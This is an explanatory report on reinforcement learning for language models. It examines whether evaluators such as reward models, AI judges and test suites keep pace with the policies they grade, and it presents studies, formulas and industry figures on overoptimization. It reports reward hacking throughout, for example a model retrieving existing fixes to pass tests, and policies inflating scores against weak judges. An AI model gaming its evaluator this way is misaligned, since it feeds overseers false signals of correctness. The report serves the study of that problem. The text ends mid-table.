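# Will the gap between AI policies and the evaluators that grade them widen or narrow?

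## What is the gap between a policy and its evaluator, and how is it measured?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, something scores the action, and an update makes high-scoring actions more frequent. Companies that build large language models use it after pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word in text. The model being trained is the *policy*, and whatever scores its answers is the *evaluator*, such as another language model or a suite of software tests. People rarely score the answers themselves because a single run can produce more of them than anyone could read. The evaluator's mistakes therefore pass into the policy, and they matter more as policies take on work that is harder to check. Whether evaluators are keeping up with policies depends first on how the gap between them is defined.

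*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) sets out the original recipe for this method, which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Developers train a model to follow instructions, collect people's preferences between answers, train a second model to predict those preferences, and then train the first model to produce answers that the second predicts people will prefer. A newer variant, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the second model with an automatic check where the task allows one, as mathematics and programming often do.

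### The training loop

Training repeats a short cycle, which Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models*, describe as collecting experience, computing rewards and updating the policy. A popular algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), shows the arithmetic. For each prompt the policy samples a group of answers, and the evaluator gives answer *i* a reward *r*ᵢ, often just 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of evaluator error, give the next step as a comparison within the group:

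*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The update raises the probability of answers with a positive *A*ᵢ and lowers the probability of the others. The updated policy then answers new prompts. Suppose the evaluator accepts two answers out of eight. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted answer has an *A*ᵢ of about +1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every *A*ᵢ is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

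Correctness appears nowhere in the formula. A wrong answer that the evaluator accepts gets the same +1.7 as a right one.

### Kinds of evaluator

A *reward model* is a language model with an added output that produces a single number. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained theirs on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer in each pair labeled, so that the numbers for two answers predict which one the labeler would prefer.

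An *AI judge* writes a verdict. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) gave a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a math problem and a proposed solution, but not the answer key, and asked whether the final answer was correct. They sampled eight verdicts and used the share that were favorable as the reward.

A *rubric* breaks a vague standard into listed criteria for a judge to score. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) used one to grade web pages separately on functional correctness, visual quality, layout and user experience. For bug-fixing tasks, the team used a *test suite*. The team took real repairs from GitHub, restored each program to its broken state, and accepted the policy's patch if the tests passed. It first checked that each suite failed on the broken program and passed on the repaired one.

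A *proof checker* such as Lean mechanically verifies that a formal proof establishes a formal statement. Proof checkers are the strictest evaluators in common use, but Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean does not verify that the formal statement captures the intended problem.

These evaluators make different kinds of errors. A program that compares final answers with a key tends to reject right answers in an unexpected format, such as "0.5" where the key has "1/2". AI judges more often err by accepting wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on a standard set of mathematics problems in which a rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives (right answers rejected) and no false positives (wrong answers accepted), while a language model produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives.

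### Goodhart's law

A test suite measures whether tests pass, and a reward model predicts a preference, but developers want working software and good answers. This difference invites the problem known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about targets in monetary policy in 1975. As usually stated, the law is that a measure stops measuring well once people turn it into a target.

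In machine learning, the *proxy reward* is the score a policy is trained on. The *gold reward* is a better measure that stands in for what the developers really want. Collecting enough human judgments for such experiments is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in place of human labelers. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels, then optimized policies against the smaller models. The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose to a peak and then fell. Training past that peak is called *overoptimization*. The gold reward's curves were regular enough for the researchers to fit formulas to them.

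*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The Qwen Team found that in 4.3% of attempts at bug-fixing tasks, one Qwen model retrieved an existing solution instead of working out a repair. Those attempts passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) follows a more formal definition from Skalse and co-authors, under which a proxy is hackable if, for some pair of policies, the one with the higher expected proxy reward has the lower expected true reward.

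Researchers also measure how far training has moved a policy from its starting point, using *KL divergence*. To estimate it, they sample answers from the trained policy, divide each answer's probability under the trained policy by its probability under the original, and average the natural logarithms of these ratios. The unit is the nat, and an unchanged policy scores zero. Best-of-*n* selection, a simple alternative to reinforcement learning that picks the highest-scoring of *n* sampled answers, has a known divergence of ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 6 nats when *n* is 1,000 and about 10 when *n* is 60,000. Gao and colleagues warn against comparing methods on this scale, because reinforcement learning produces a much larger divergence than best-of-*n* selection for a similar change in reward.

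### Three meanings of the gap

The *resource gap* is the difference between policy and evaluator in parameters, data and computation. The usual measure is a ratio. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), Wang paired small policies with judges that had between 0.39 and 16.4 times as many parameters. But parameter counts leave out a good deal. Kenton and colleagues sampled a judge eight times, which multiplied its computation without changing its size. A test suite has no parameters, but it takes labor to write and machine time to run.

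The *skill gap is* how far an evaluator falls short in telling a particular policy's good outputs from its bad ones. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines two rates that together measure it, the probability of accepting a right answer and the probability of rejecting a wrong one. Both are necessary because an evaluator that accepts everything scores perfectly on right answers. The rejection rate varies widely with the kind of evaluator. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) found that public tests caught 82–91% of wrong programs and that simple constraint checks caught 35–56% of wrong answers to logic puzzles. Models looking for errors in their own answers to olympiad mathematics problems caught 9–13%.

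The simplest single-number summary of the two rates is *J*, the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. Gupta and Joshi show that the learning signal in training is proportional to *J* if the evaluator's errors depend only on whether an answer is right and are otherwise random. At *J* = 0, the evaluator accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so the rewards carry no information about correctness. For evaluators that give a graded score, researchers often report AUC, the probability that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one. Wang measured the judge's lead over the policy by converting the judge's AUC and the policy's accuracy to log-odds and subtracting the second from the first.

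All these figures come from a fixed set of answers, which is a weakness because training changes the answers a policy gives. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a case in which a judge with 79.2% test accuracy trained a better policy than a later, more accurate version of the same judge.

The *proxy-gold gap* is the proxy score minus the gold score, on a common scale. Gao and colleagues interpret it as a sign of how much the policy is exploiting its evaluator. In one of Wang's pairings, a policy with half a billion parameters was trained on school mathematics problems against a judge 6.3 times its size. At the start, the judge accepted 57% of the policy's answers to held-out problems, and 33% of all the answers were correct, a gap of 24 points. After 150 steps, the judge accepted 91% and 25% were correct, a gap of 66 points. The resource gap stayed the same throughout,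 in the evaluator's favor.

Computing this gap requires a gold measure, and gold measures have faults too. Wang rechecked 300 answers that the judge had accepted but that had been marked wrong against the answer key, and found that the policy's final answer had been misread in 5.7% of them. A harder limitation is that most such experiments use mathematics or code, where an answer key or a fuller set of tests exists. Kenton and colleagues note that anyone who has such labels would normally train on them directly, so the gap is easiest to measure on the tasks where developers least need an AI judge.

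### An example with acceptance rates

These invented numbers show how the measures can give different results. Policy A answers 60% of questions correctly, and its evaluator accepts 95% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Policy B, a stronger model, answers 80% correctly. The same evaluator accepts 95% of B's right answers, but it also accepts 60% of the wrong ones because B's mistakes are subtler.

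| Out of 100 answers | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 80 |
| Right and accepted | 57 | 76 |
| Wrong and accepted | 12 | 12 |
| Accepted in total | 69 | 88 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 83% | 86% |
| Share of wrong answers rejected | 70% | 40% |
| Proxy score minus gold score | 9 points | 8 points |

The evaluator catches 70% of policy A's errors but only 40% of policy B's, and *J* falls from 0.65 to 0.35. B makes half as many mistakes as A, but just as many get through. Rejections are also less reliable, since 3 of the 31 answers rejected from A were right, against 4 of the 12 rejected from B. Someone who inspected only the accepted answers would miss this decline and conclude that the evaluator had improved slightly. The proxy-gold gap also misses it, narrowing by a point because B leaves fewer wrong answers for the evaluator to misjudge.

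The same effect appears in real data. Xu and colleagues ran public tests on programs that one small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote for two collections of programming problems. The tests caught wrong programs at similar rates, 88% in the first collection and 91% in the second. Yet 65% of the programs that passed were wrong in the first collection, compared with 21% in the second, largely because the model could solve far fewer of the first collection's problems. The share of accepted programs that are correct depends heavily on the policy, so it is a poor measure of how good the evaluator is.

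Evaluators also detect fewer errors when the model they grade is stronger. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models grade one another's answers. On mathematics, one fixed evaluator, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by the fairly weak Llama-3.1-8B and only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Acceptance of right answers stayed high across nearly all pairings. They explain that weak models contradict themselves or make visible slips, whereas a strong model that misses a case early on tends to reason consistently from the mistake, so the result looks like a sound solution. The study compares separate models, not stages of one model's training, so it is only indirect evidence of how a policy's improvement might affect its evaluator.

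### Why the direction matters

An evaluator well ahead of its policy misses few mistakes, so training on its verdicts mostly reinforces right answers. When the evaluator falls behind, it accepts a growing share of the policy's remaining mistakes, and training makes those mistakes more frequent. The mistakes can be simple. One of Wang's policies correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The judge, nearly five times the policy's size, accepted the answer.

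Kenton and colleagues deliberately tested the unfavorable case, in which the policy overtakes its judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems, and the policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. With the judge's verdict as its reward, the policy's score kept rising while its true accuracy peaked at about 73% and then declined, and the judge's verdicts tracked the truth less and less closely. A still weaker judge led to faster hacking. These results don't show whether the decline happened because the judge was weaker than the policy or simply because the judge was poor, and Wang's twelve pairings were too few to separate the two explanations.

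A policy's reward can rise while the share of its answers that are both right and accepted falls. Let *p* be the share of answers the evaluator accepts and *q* the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share both right and accepted is then *p*(1 − *q*). For policy B that is 0.88 × 0.86, or 76%. If further training raises *p* to 92% but also raises *q* from 14% to 20%, the reward improves but the share both right and accepted falls to 74%. Moya and colleagues derive the general result that, for an evaluator that never rejects a right answer, correctness falls whenever the loss from a rising *q* outweighs the gain from a rising *p*.

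They also prove that the training record alone cannot show this, even if it contains every prompt, answer, score and gradient. The evaluator gives the same reward to a right answer and to an error it accepts, so the record would look the same if all the accepted answers were right. The theorem is a worst case and assumes no outside knowledge of which answers are correct, though a mathematician reading the logs would have some. In their experiments, correctness labels for a portion of the accepted answers were enough to both reduce accepted errors and raise accuracy. Those labels have to come from a person or system that can spot the errors the evaluator missed, and such a checker may be harder to find as the policy gets stronger.

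## How much of the parameters, data and compute goes to the evaluator?

Developers who want a better evaluator can make it larger, train it on more data or let it spend longer on each answer. According to the laboratories' technical reports, OpenAI's evaluator in 2022 was a small fraction of the size of its largest policy. By 2026, NVIDIA was using evaluators at least as large as the policy, and DeepSeek had merged the policy and evaluator into one model.

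### From a small scorer to a full-size judge

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, in versions of up to 175 billion parameters and scored them all with the same 6-billion-parameter reward model, about 1/29 the size of the largest policy (Ouyang et al., 2022). Other laboratories soon closed this gap. Meta started the reward models for Llama 2 (2023) from checkpoints of the chat model itself, and NVIDIA built the reward model for Nemotron-4 (2024) on the same 340-billion-parameter base as the policy.

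Many newer evaluators are AI judges rather than reward models that output only a number, and the judges seem to benefit more from extra parameters. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports substantial gains for judges between 7 and 32 billion parameters, but only marginal gains for number-only reward models, even at 70 billion.

NVIDIA's recent reports allow a comparison across several of its policies. The models are mixtures of experts, which send each token (a word or piece of a word) through only some of their parameters, so the computation per token depends on the number of active parameters rather than the total. For Nano, a policy with about 30 billion parameters and 3 billion active, NVIDIA trained a judge from Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open Alibaba model with 235 billion parameters and 22 billion active. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), this judge compares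 two answers by reasoning through their strengths and weaknesses, scoring each for helpfulness and ranking the pair. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that NVIDIA started from the same Qwen model to train the judge for Super, a policy with 120 billion parameters. The judge therefore went from about eight times the policy's total size to about twice.

The next policy, Ultra, has 550 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the Qwen judge. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that NVIDIA had noticed larger policies increasingly exploiting weaknesses in smaller reward models, so it trained a new judge from an early version of Ultra. NVIDIA later released this judge alongside the policy. The two have the same architecture and size.

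In October 2026 NVIDIA went back to a smaller policy and kept the large judge. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter policy whose chat training used a new variant of the Ultra judge, which would make the judge about 4.6 times the policy's size. NVIDIA trained the variant with a penalty for long reasoning to reduce the compute it used.

Across the four policies, the ratio of judge size to policy size was about 8, then 2, then 1, then 4.6. It varied with policy size more than with any steady change in priorities. A developer can use a larger existing model to judge a small policy, but the largest policy anywhere can't have a judge bigger than itself unless someone builds a larger model just for grading.

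Some developers still use small evaluators. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes training CompassMax-V3-Thinking, a policy on the scale of a hundred billion parameters, for the online retailer Shopee. The judge that graded its answers had 8 billion parameters, and the developers froze it before reinforcement learning began. When there was a reference answer, the policy got a reward of 1 if the judge rated its answer at least as good as the reference, and 0 otherwise.

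| Technical report | Policy, total (active) | Evaluator for open-ended answers | Evaluator, total (active) | Ratio of totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, largest version | 175B | Separate reward model | 6B | 0.03 |
| Nemotron-4 | 340B | Reward model from the same base | 340B | 1 |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | 30B (3B) | Judge trained from Qwen3 | 235B (22B) | 8 |
| *Each Prompt Matters* | Hundred-billion scale | Judge trained from a small Qwen3 | 8B | Under 0.1 |
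| *Nemotron 3 Super* | 120B (12B) | Judge trained from Qwen3 | 235B (22B) | 2 |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550B (55B) | Judge trained from the policy | 550B (55B) | 1 |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | 120B (12B) | Variant of the Ultra judge | 550B (55B) | 4.6 |

One ratio cannot describe a whole training run, because developers use different evaluators for different tasks. For mathematics and science questions, NVIDIA graded the 3.5 Super policy with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which activates only 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters, about the same as the policy's 12 billion. NVIDIA graded programs by running them against tests. The Chinese developer Z.ai combines several evaluators on general tasks (*GLM-5*, 2026). Fixed rules are precise but cover few qualities. Reward models that output only a number are efficient and consistent but easier to exploit than models that write out their judgments,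 which give noisier scores.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish how many parameters their leading models and graders have, or how many verdicts they collect per answer. The trend in the table therefore comes from companies that release their models' weights. A company that keeps its weights private could be using a large unreleased model to grade a smaller public one, or a small model to grade its best one, and outsiders couldn't tell which.

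### Policies that grade themselves

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, for tasks that are hard to check automatically, DeepSeek stopped using reward models that output only a number and had the policy itself grade answers against rubrics. Reinforcement learning trains the same network to answer and to judge. The larger of the two V4 models has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and so does its evaluator. With this design, the parameter gap between policy and evaluator is zero at any model size.

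Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *URPO*, tested a similar design on a small scale against a separate judge. They trained a single 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a mixture of three kinds of task:

- On mathematics and coding problems, a program checks the model's answer.
- On questions for which people or other AI systems have already ranked several answers, the model scores those answers and earns a reward for reproducing the ranking.
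- On open-ended instructions, the model writes eight answers and then scores all eight itself. Its scores become the rewards.

The reward for reproducing a ranking is Kendall's τ, the number of pairs of answers in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the number of pairs. With three answers there are three pairs, so a model that orders two correctly and one wrongly earns (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. The researchers left out the open-ended instructions for the first 100 training steps, so that the model learned to judge before its judgments affected its own training.

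The comparison model also started from Qwen2.5-7B, but its rewards on open-ended tasks came from a separate, frozen judge trained on the same preference data.

| Test | Separate judge | One model for both roles |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (following instructions, graded by GPT-4o) | 42.24 | 44.84 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (competition mathematics) | 12.08 | 16.46 |
| RewardBench (picking the better answer) | 83.55 | 85.15 |

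The gains are modest. The two AIME contests together have 60 problems, so the number solved rose from about seven to about ten. When Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, the combined model scored higher on AlpacaEval (39.25 against 36.77) but slightly lower on AIME (21.25 against 22.50).

The RewardBench score comes from a different training run than the other two scores in its column. That run included no open-ended instructions, so the model never graded its own answers for reward. The score is evidence that practice on mathematics and code improves a judge, but it isn't evidence about self-grading. A run with self-grading but no mathematics or code scored 84.70, still a little above the separate judge.

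Human or AI preference data mattered most. Without it, the combined model scored 62.39 on RewardBench, not much better than the untrained base model's 57.22. A model that grades itself saves the developer from training and storing a second one, but in this experiment it still needed outside judgments to learn from.

### Evaluators that act as agents

Some evaluators now investigate an answer before they score it, by running programs and opening files. *The Verification Horizon* describes one that the Qwen Team built to check, before training, whether each programming task's instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. The evaluator receives the task, its tests and a working copy of the software, and explores them by issuing commands. In the team's trials, this took the model between 24 and 37 turns on average, and one configuration needed as many as 92. The team ran the evaluator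 three or five times on each task and took a majority vote, so a single task could require more than a hundred turns.

The judges in those trials were Qwen-Plus and Qwen-Max, while the team trained a policy from the lighter Qwen-Turbo line on the approved tasks. But this judge inspects each task once and the policy attempts it many times, so the judge uses much less compute per attempt than you would expect from its number of turns. Agents that grade the attempts can't spread their compute this way. For web design, the team used a judge that opens each generated page in a live browser and tests its functions. For long projects, an agent inspects the finished code over several rounds. An agent the size of the policy uses far more compute working for thirty turns than a judge of the same size uses to write a paragraph.

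Developers may also use a lighter evaluator to save compute. *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommendation system whose developers built an agent judge, then trained a lightweight reward model to imitate its verdicts. The policy learns from the reward model, so the evaluator used in training is lighter than the best one the developers have. The reward model also gives finer-grained scores than the judge's three quality labels.

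### How much computation a judge takes

We can roughly estimate the compute these choices require. A language model performs about two operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes, and training on a token takes about six per parameter. A policy with *N* parameters that writes an answer of *T* tokens and then trains on it uses about 8*NT* operations. A judge with *M* parameters that reads the answer and writes a verdict of *t* tokens uses about 2*M*(*T* + *t*). For mixture-of-experts models, *N* and *M* are the numbers of active parameters.

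Suppose an answer has 10,000 tokens and a verdict has 2,000. The policy's part then costs 80,000*N* operations.

| Evaluator | Operations per answer | Evaluator's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1/29 the policy's size, reading only | 690*N* | 0.9% |
| Judge one tenth the policy's size | 2,400*N* | 3% |
| Judge the policy's size | 24,000*N* | 23% |
| Judge 4.6 times the policy's size | 110,000*N* | 58% |
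| Sixteen votes by a judge the policy's size | 384,000*N* | 83% |

The first row uses InstructGPT's proportions, and the fourth uses those of the 3.5 Super policy and its Ultra-based judge. Self-grading doesn't save compute here, because a policy uses as much compute to read and judge its own answer as a separate judge of equal size would.

The judge's share of compute also depends on the length of its verdict. The sample code in NVIDIA's (2026) description of the Ultra judge allows up to 24,576 tokens of output. A verdict of that length would raise a same-size judge's share from 23% to 46%.

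Comparing answers in pairs multiplies the judge's computation. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a training run in which the judge compared every pair of answers to each prompt. Sixteen answers make 120 pairs, and the judge must read both answers in each. Under the same assumptions, a same-size judge would take 80% of the computation. For 3.5 Super, NVIDIA compared each of the policy's answers with one fixed answer from another model, Gemma 4 31B. That requires 16 comparisons instead of 120 and would lower the judge's share to 35%.

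These figures could easily be too high. Much of a policy's output is reasoning that comes before the final answer, and a judge may not need to read it. If a same-size judge reads only a 1,000-token final answer, its share drops from 23% to 7%. Processing the answer once and reusing that work for all sixteen votes lowers their share from 83% to 51%. On the other hand, the formula leaves out the compute for training the judge and the machine time for running test suites. NVIDIA allowed up to two hours for each attempt at the software, search and terminal tasks on which it trained 3.5 Super.

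Several of these systems now use a different kind of evaluator in the last stage of training. In on-policy distillation, the policy generates an answer, and a specialized teacher model scores each token by the probability the teacher would have given it. DeepSeek replaced a stage of mixed reinforcement learning with this method, and NVIDIA and Z.ai also use it. The teacher generates no text, so a teacher the size of the policy uses 2*NT* operations, or 20% of the total.

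### Labels, environments and money

The number of human comparisons used to train evaluators has not grown along with the models. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts, and Meta collected more than a million comparisons for Llama 2. For Nemotron-4's reward model, NVIDIA used only about 10,000 human-annotated examples. DeepSeek reports that its self-grading policy needed only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations." In experiments by Lu and colleagues, doubling the proportion of preference data raised the RewardBench score only from 85.15 to 85.31.

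A judge built from the policy also inherits the policy's training data. NVIDIA lists 14.8 trillion tokens of training data for the Ultra judge, most of it the general text and code on which the company trained Ultra. The preference data added at the end is a small share of the total. By this measure, the data gap between policy and judge has almost disappeared, but the two are likely to share some blind spots as a result.

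Much of the effort that once went into comparisons now goes into *environments*, which are tasks packaged with the software and checks needed to score them. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super on 21 environments and 37 datasets. For GLM-5, Z.ai turned real software problems into more than 10,000 environments covering nine programming languages. Z.ai automated much of the work. A language model wrote the code that interprets each project's test results, and for some other tasks a coding agent drafted the task, ran a validation script on it and revised it until it passed. People still contribute where expertise is scarce. For example, Z.ai worked with outside annotation companies to develop mathematics and science questions.

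Few spending figures are public, and most date from 2025. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments over the following year. Reuters reported that Surge AI, which sells human-labeled data to AI companies, had more than $1 billion in revenue in 2024. Neither figure shows spending on evaluators alone, because an environment includes the task as well as its grader, and AI companies buy labels for many purposes.

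Reinforcement learning's share of training compute also varies widely. DeepSeek put the post-training budget for V3.2 (2025) at more than 10% of the pretraining budget, while xAI described reinforcement learning for Grok 4 (2025) as similar in scale to pretraining. A judge that takes 23% of reinforcement learning compute would account for about 2% of all training compute for V3.2 and about 12% for Grok 4.

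### Has the resource gap narrowed?

Evaluators now have more parameters relative to the policies they grade, at least for open-ended answers and among developers who publish the details. InstructGPT's evaluator had 3% as many parameters as its largest policy, whereas NVIDIA's and DeepSeek's largest 2026 models had evaluators of the same size as themselves. The evaluator's share of the computation per answer has grown even more, from under 1% to perhaps a fifth or more, because evaluators now generate text as well as read it. The Shopee model is a clear exception, and the figures for closed laboratories are unknown.

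The gap has probably narrowed about as far as it can for the largest models. When the same model serves as both policy and judge, adding parameters enlarges both, so only extra votes, longer reasoning or investigation can increase the evaluator's share of compute. These methods require more compute for every answer, which may be why NVIDIA shortened its judge's reasoning soon after enlarging the judge.

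The change also covers only part of training. When NVIDIA combined its specialized teachers into the final 3.5 Super, the teacher trained with the large chat judge handled 20% of the prompts in the first stage and 30% in the second. Software tasks relied on tests, which have no parameters to compare with the policy's.

Equal size does not close the skill gap either. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, the models that scored 62 and 85 on RewardBench had the same number of parameters and differed only in their training data.

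## How do policy size and evaluator size interact in controlled experiments?

A laboratory's technical report gives the model sizes its developers chose, but rarely shows what would have happened with other sizes. Researchers have tested this on smaller models by varying the size of the policy or the evaluator, keeping the rest of the training recipe the same, and measuring how the resource gap affects gold reward and the proxy-gold gap. In most of these experiments, a larger evaluator helps, but the results differ on whether a larger policy exploits a fixed evaluator sooner.

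### Scaling laws for the evaluator

In 2022, Gao and colleagues trained each of their proxy reward models on 90,000 pairs of answers and optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against it. As the policy changed, they recorded its gold reward *R* and its distance *d* from the starting point, where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence. The results fit two formulas:

- Best-of-*n* selection: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
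- Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The logarithm is natural, *R* starts at zero, and one unit of *R* is one standard deviation of the gold scores. The coefficient α describes how fast gold reward initially rises, and β describes how strongly further optimization reduces the gain. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it later predicted their results for up to 60,000.

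Gao and colleagues connect α with random noise in the reward model. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise. An answer with a high proxy reward is then partly good and partly lucky. If the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, gold reward rises half as much as proxy reward. This noise makes gold reward rise more slowly than proxy reward, but it can't make gold reward fall.

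They attribute the fall, and so most of β, to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

Under reinforcement learning, a single value of α fit reward models of every size, while β fell steadily as the reward model grew. A larger reward model therefore did little to speed early progress but delayed the decline in gold reward. The decline begins at the peak, where the derivative of gold reward, α − β log *d* − β, equals zero. This gives log *d* = α/β − 1, and substituting it into the formula gives a peak reward of *R* = β*d*. The table uses invented coefficients, with α = 1 in both columns.

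| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance *d* at the peak | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 7.4 nats | 20 nats |
| Gold reward at the peak | 1.36 | 1.79 |
| KL divergence at which gold reward is back to zero | 55 nats | 148 nats |

Lowering β by a fifth lets the policy move nearly three times as far from its starting point, in nats, before gold reward declines, and raises peak gold reward by about a third. The policy with the better evaluator (the lower β) peaks at 20 nats. At that distance, the other policy's gold reward has fallen from its peak of 1.36 to 1.12.

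Gao and colleagues also extended the formula to reward models that developers retrain during a run. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) derives a law in which the amount of preference data limits performance.

### Larger policies against the same evaluator

To test the effect of policy size, Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against a reward model with 12 million. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, so the larger one did not overoptimize much sooner. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from training. A reward model with 3 billion parameters gave similar results.

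The larger policy drifted more slowly, with a lower KL divergence after the same number of training steps. One hypothesis in the paper is that a larger policy starts out better at imitating the human-written examples but doesn't put any more pressure on the reward model.

The researchers warned that they might have missed a trend because they tested only two policy sizes. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the formulas might not hold for models that can.

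Experiments with newer and larger models have given a similar result. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the answers against rubrics. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) rescored them, but its scores were not used in training.

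Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share of a policy's newly credited rubric criteria that all three panel members rejected. For each of the three policies, this share started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The larger policies earned higher panel scores throughout. Panel scores peaked at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter policy, at step 200 for the 14-billion one, and at step 400, the end of the run, for the 32-billion one.

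Changing the evaluator made more difference than changing the policy size. When a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the 7-billion-parameter policy during training, the share of new credits that the panel rejected stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. The panel's members agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts agree with one another, though the panel is not a perfect gold measure.

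The finding that larger policies gain less from a fixed evaluator also holds at greater scale. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) used a 32-billion-parameter reward model to train policies of 9 billion to 200 billion parameters. The average gain on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. They suspect that errors in the reward model limit the gains. But a stronger policy also has fewer mistakes left to correct, so a smaller gain doesn't by itself show that the policy exploits the reward model more.

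### Fixed formulas and built-in evaluators

Two older lines of work cover opposite extremes, one with a fixed formula as the evaluator and the other with an evaluator that is part of the policy and grows with it.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained small neural networks in four simulations: road traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed reward formulas and varied the size of the networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. For five of the nine formulas, larger networks earned more reward under the flawed formula but less true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size.

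In the traffic simulation, for example, the true goal was to shorten commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge a car onto a highway while slowing the other traffic only a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway didn't have to slow down, but the stopped car's commute grew without limit. A developer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning. In the Atari game, however, larger networks flew better and did well on both the proxy and the true reward.

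*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studies methods that don't use a separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The amount by which training has raised an answer's probability acts as an implicit reward, so the same parameters hold both policy and evaluator.

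"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" tested methods that train a policy on human preferences without a separate reward model. Models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters learned to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones. These methods also led to overoptimization, and Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fit the win rates well. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest was the least prone to decline. This fits the earlier finding that larger reward models are harder to exploit, because the policy in these methods is also its own implicit evaluator, so enlarging one enlarges the other. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a policy outgrows a separate evaluator.

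### A case in which larger policies peaked sooner

The main evidence against Gao and colleagues' policy-size result comes from *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, which Raychev, Lile and Rafailov published in October 2026. They trained policies to write short stories, a task with no answer key. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to predict which of two Reddit stories received more votes. It predicted correctly for 79% of held-out pairs.

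The gold judge then labeled pairs of stories, and the researchers used them to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these judges learned from the labels to answer immediately, while others learned through reinforcement learning to reason first. The researchers also trained policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. At each training step, a policy wrote two stories for each prompt, a judge compared them in both orders, and a DPO update favored the winner.

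The researchers rated the policies in Elo points, as in chess, based on the gold judge's comparisons. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 400 points to about 91%. The table shows the results when the judge had 4 billion parameters and the policy's size varied. Training lasted about 460 steps.

| Policy size | Step at which gold rating peaked, reasoning judge | Peak with answer-only judge minus peak with reasoning judge (95% interval) |
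|---|---|---|
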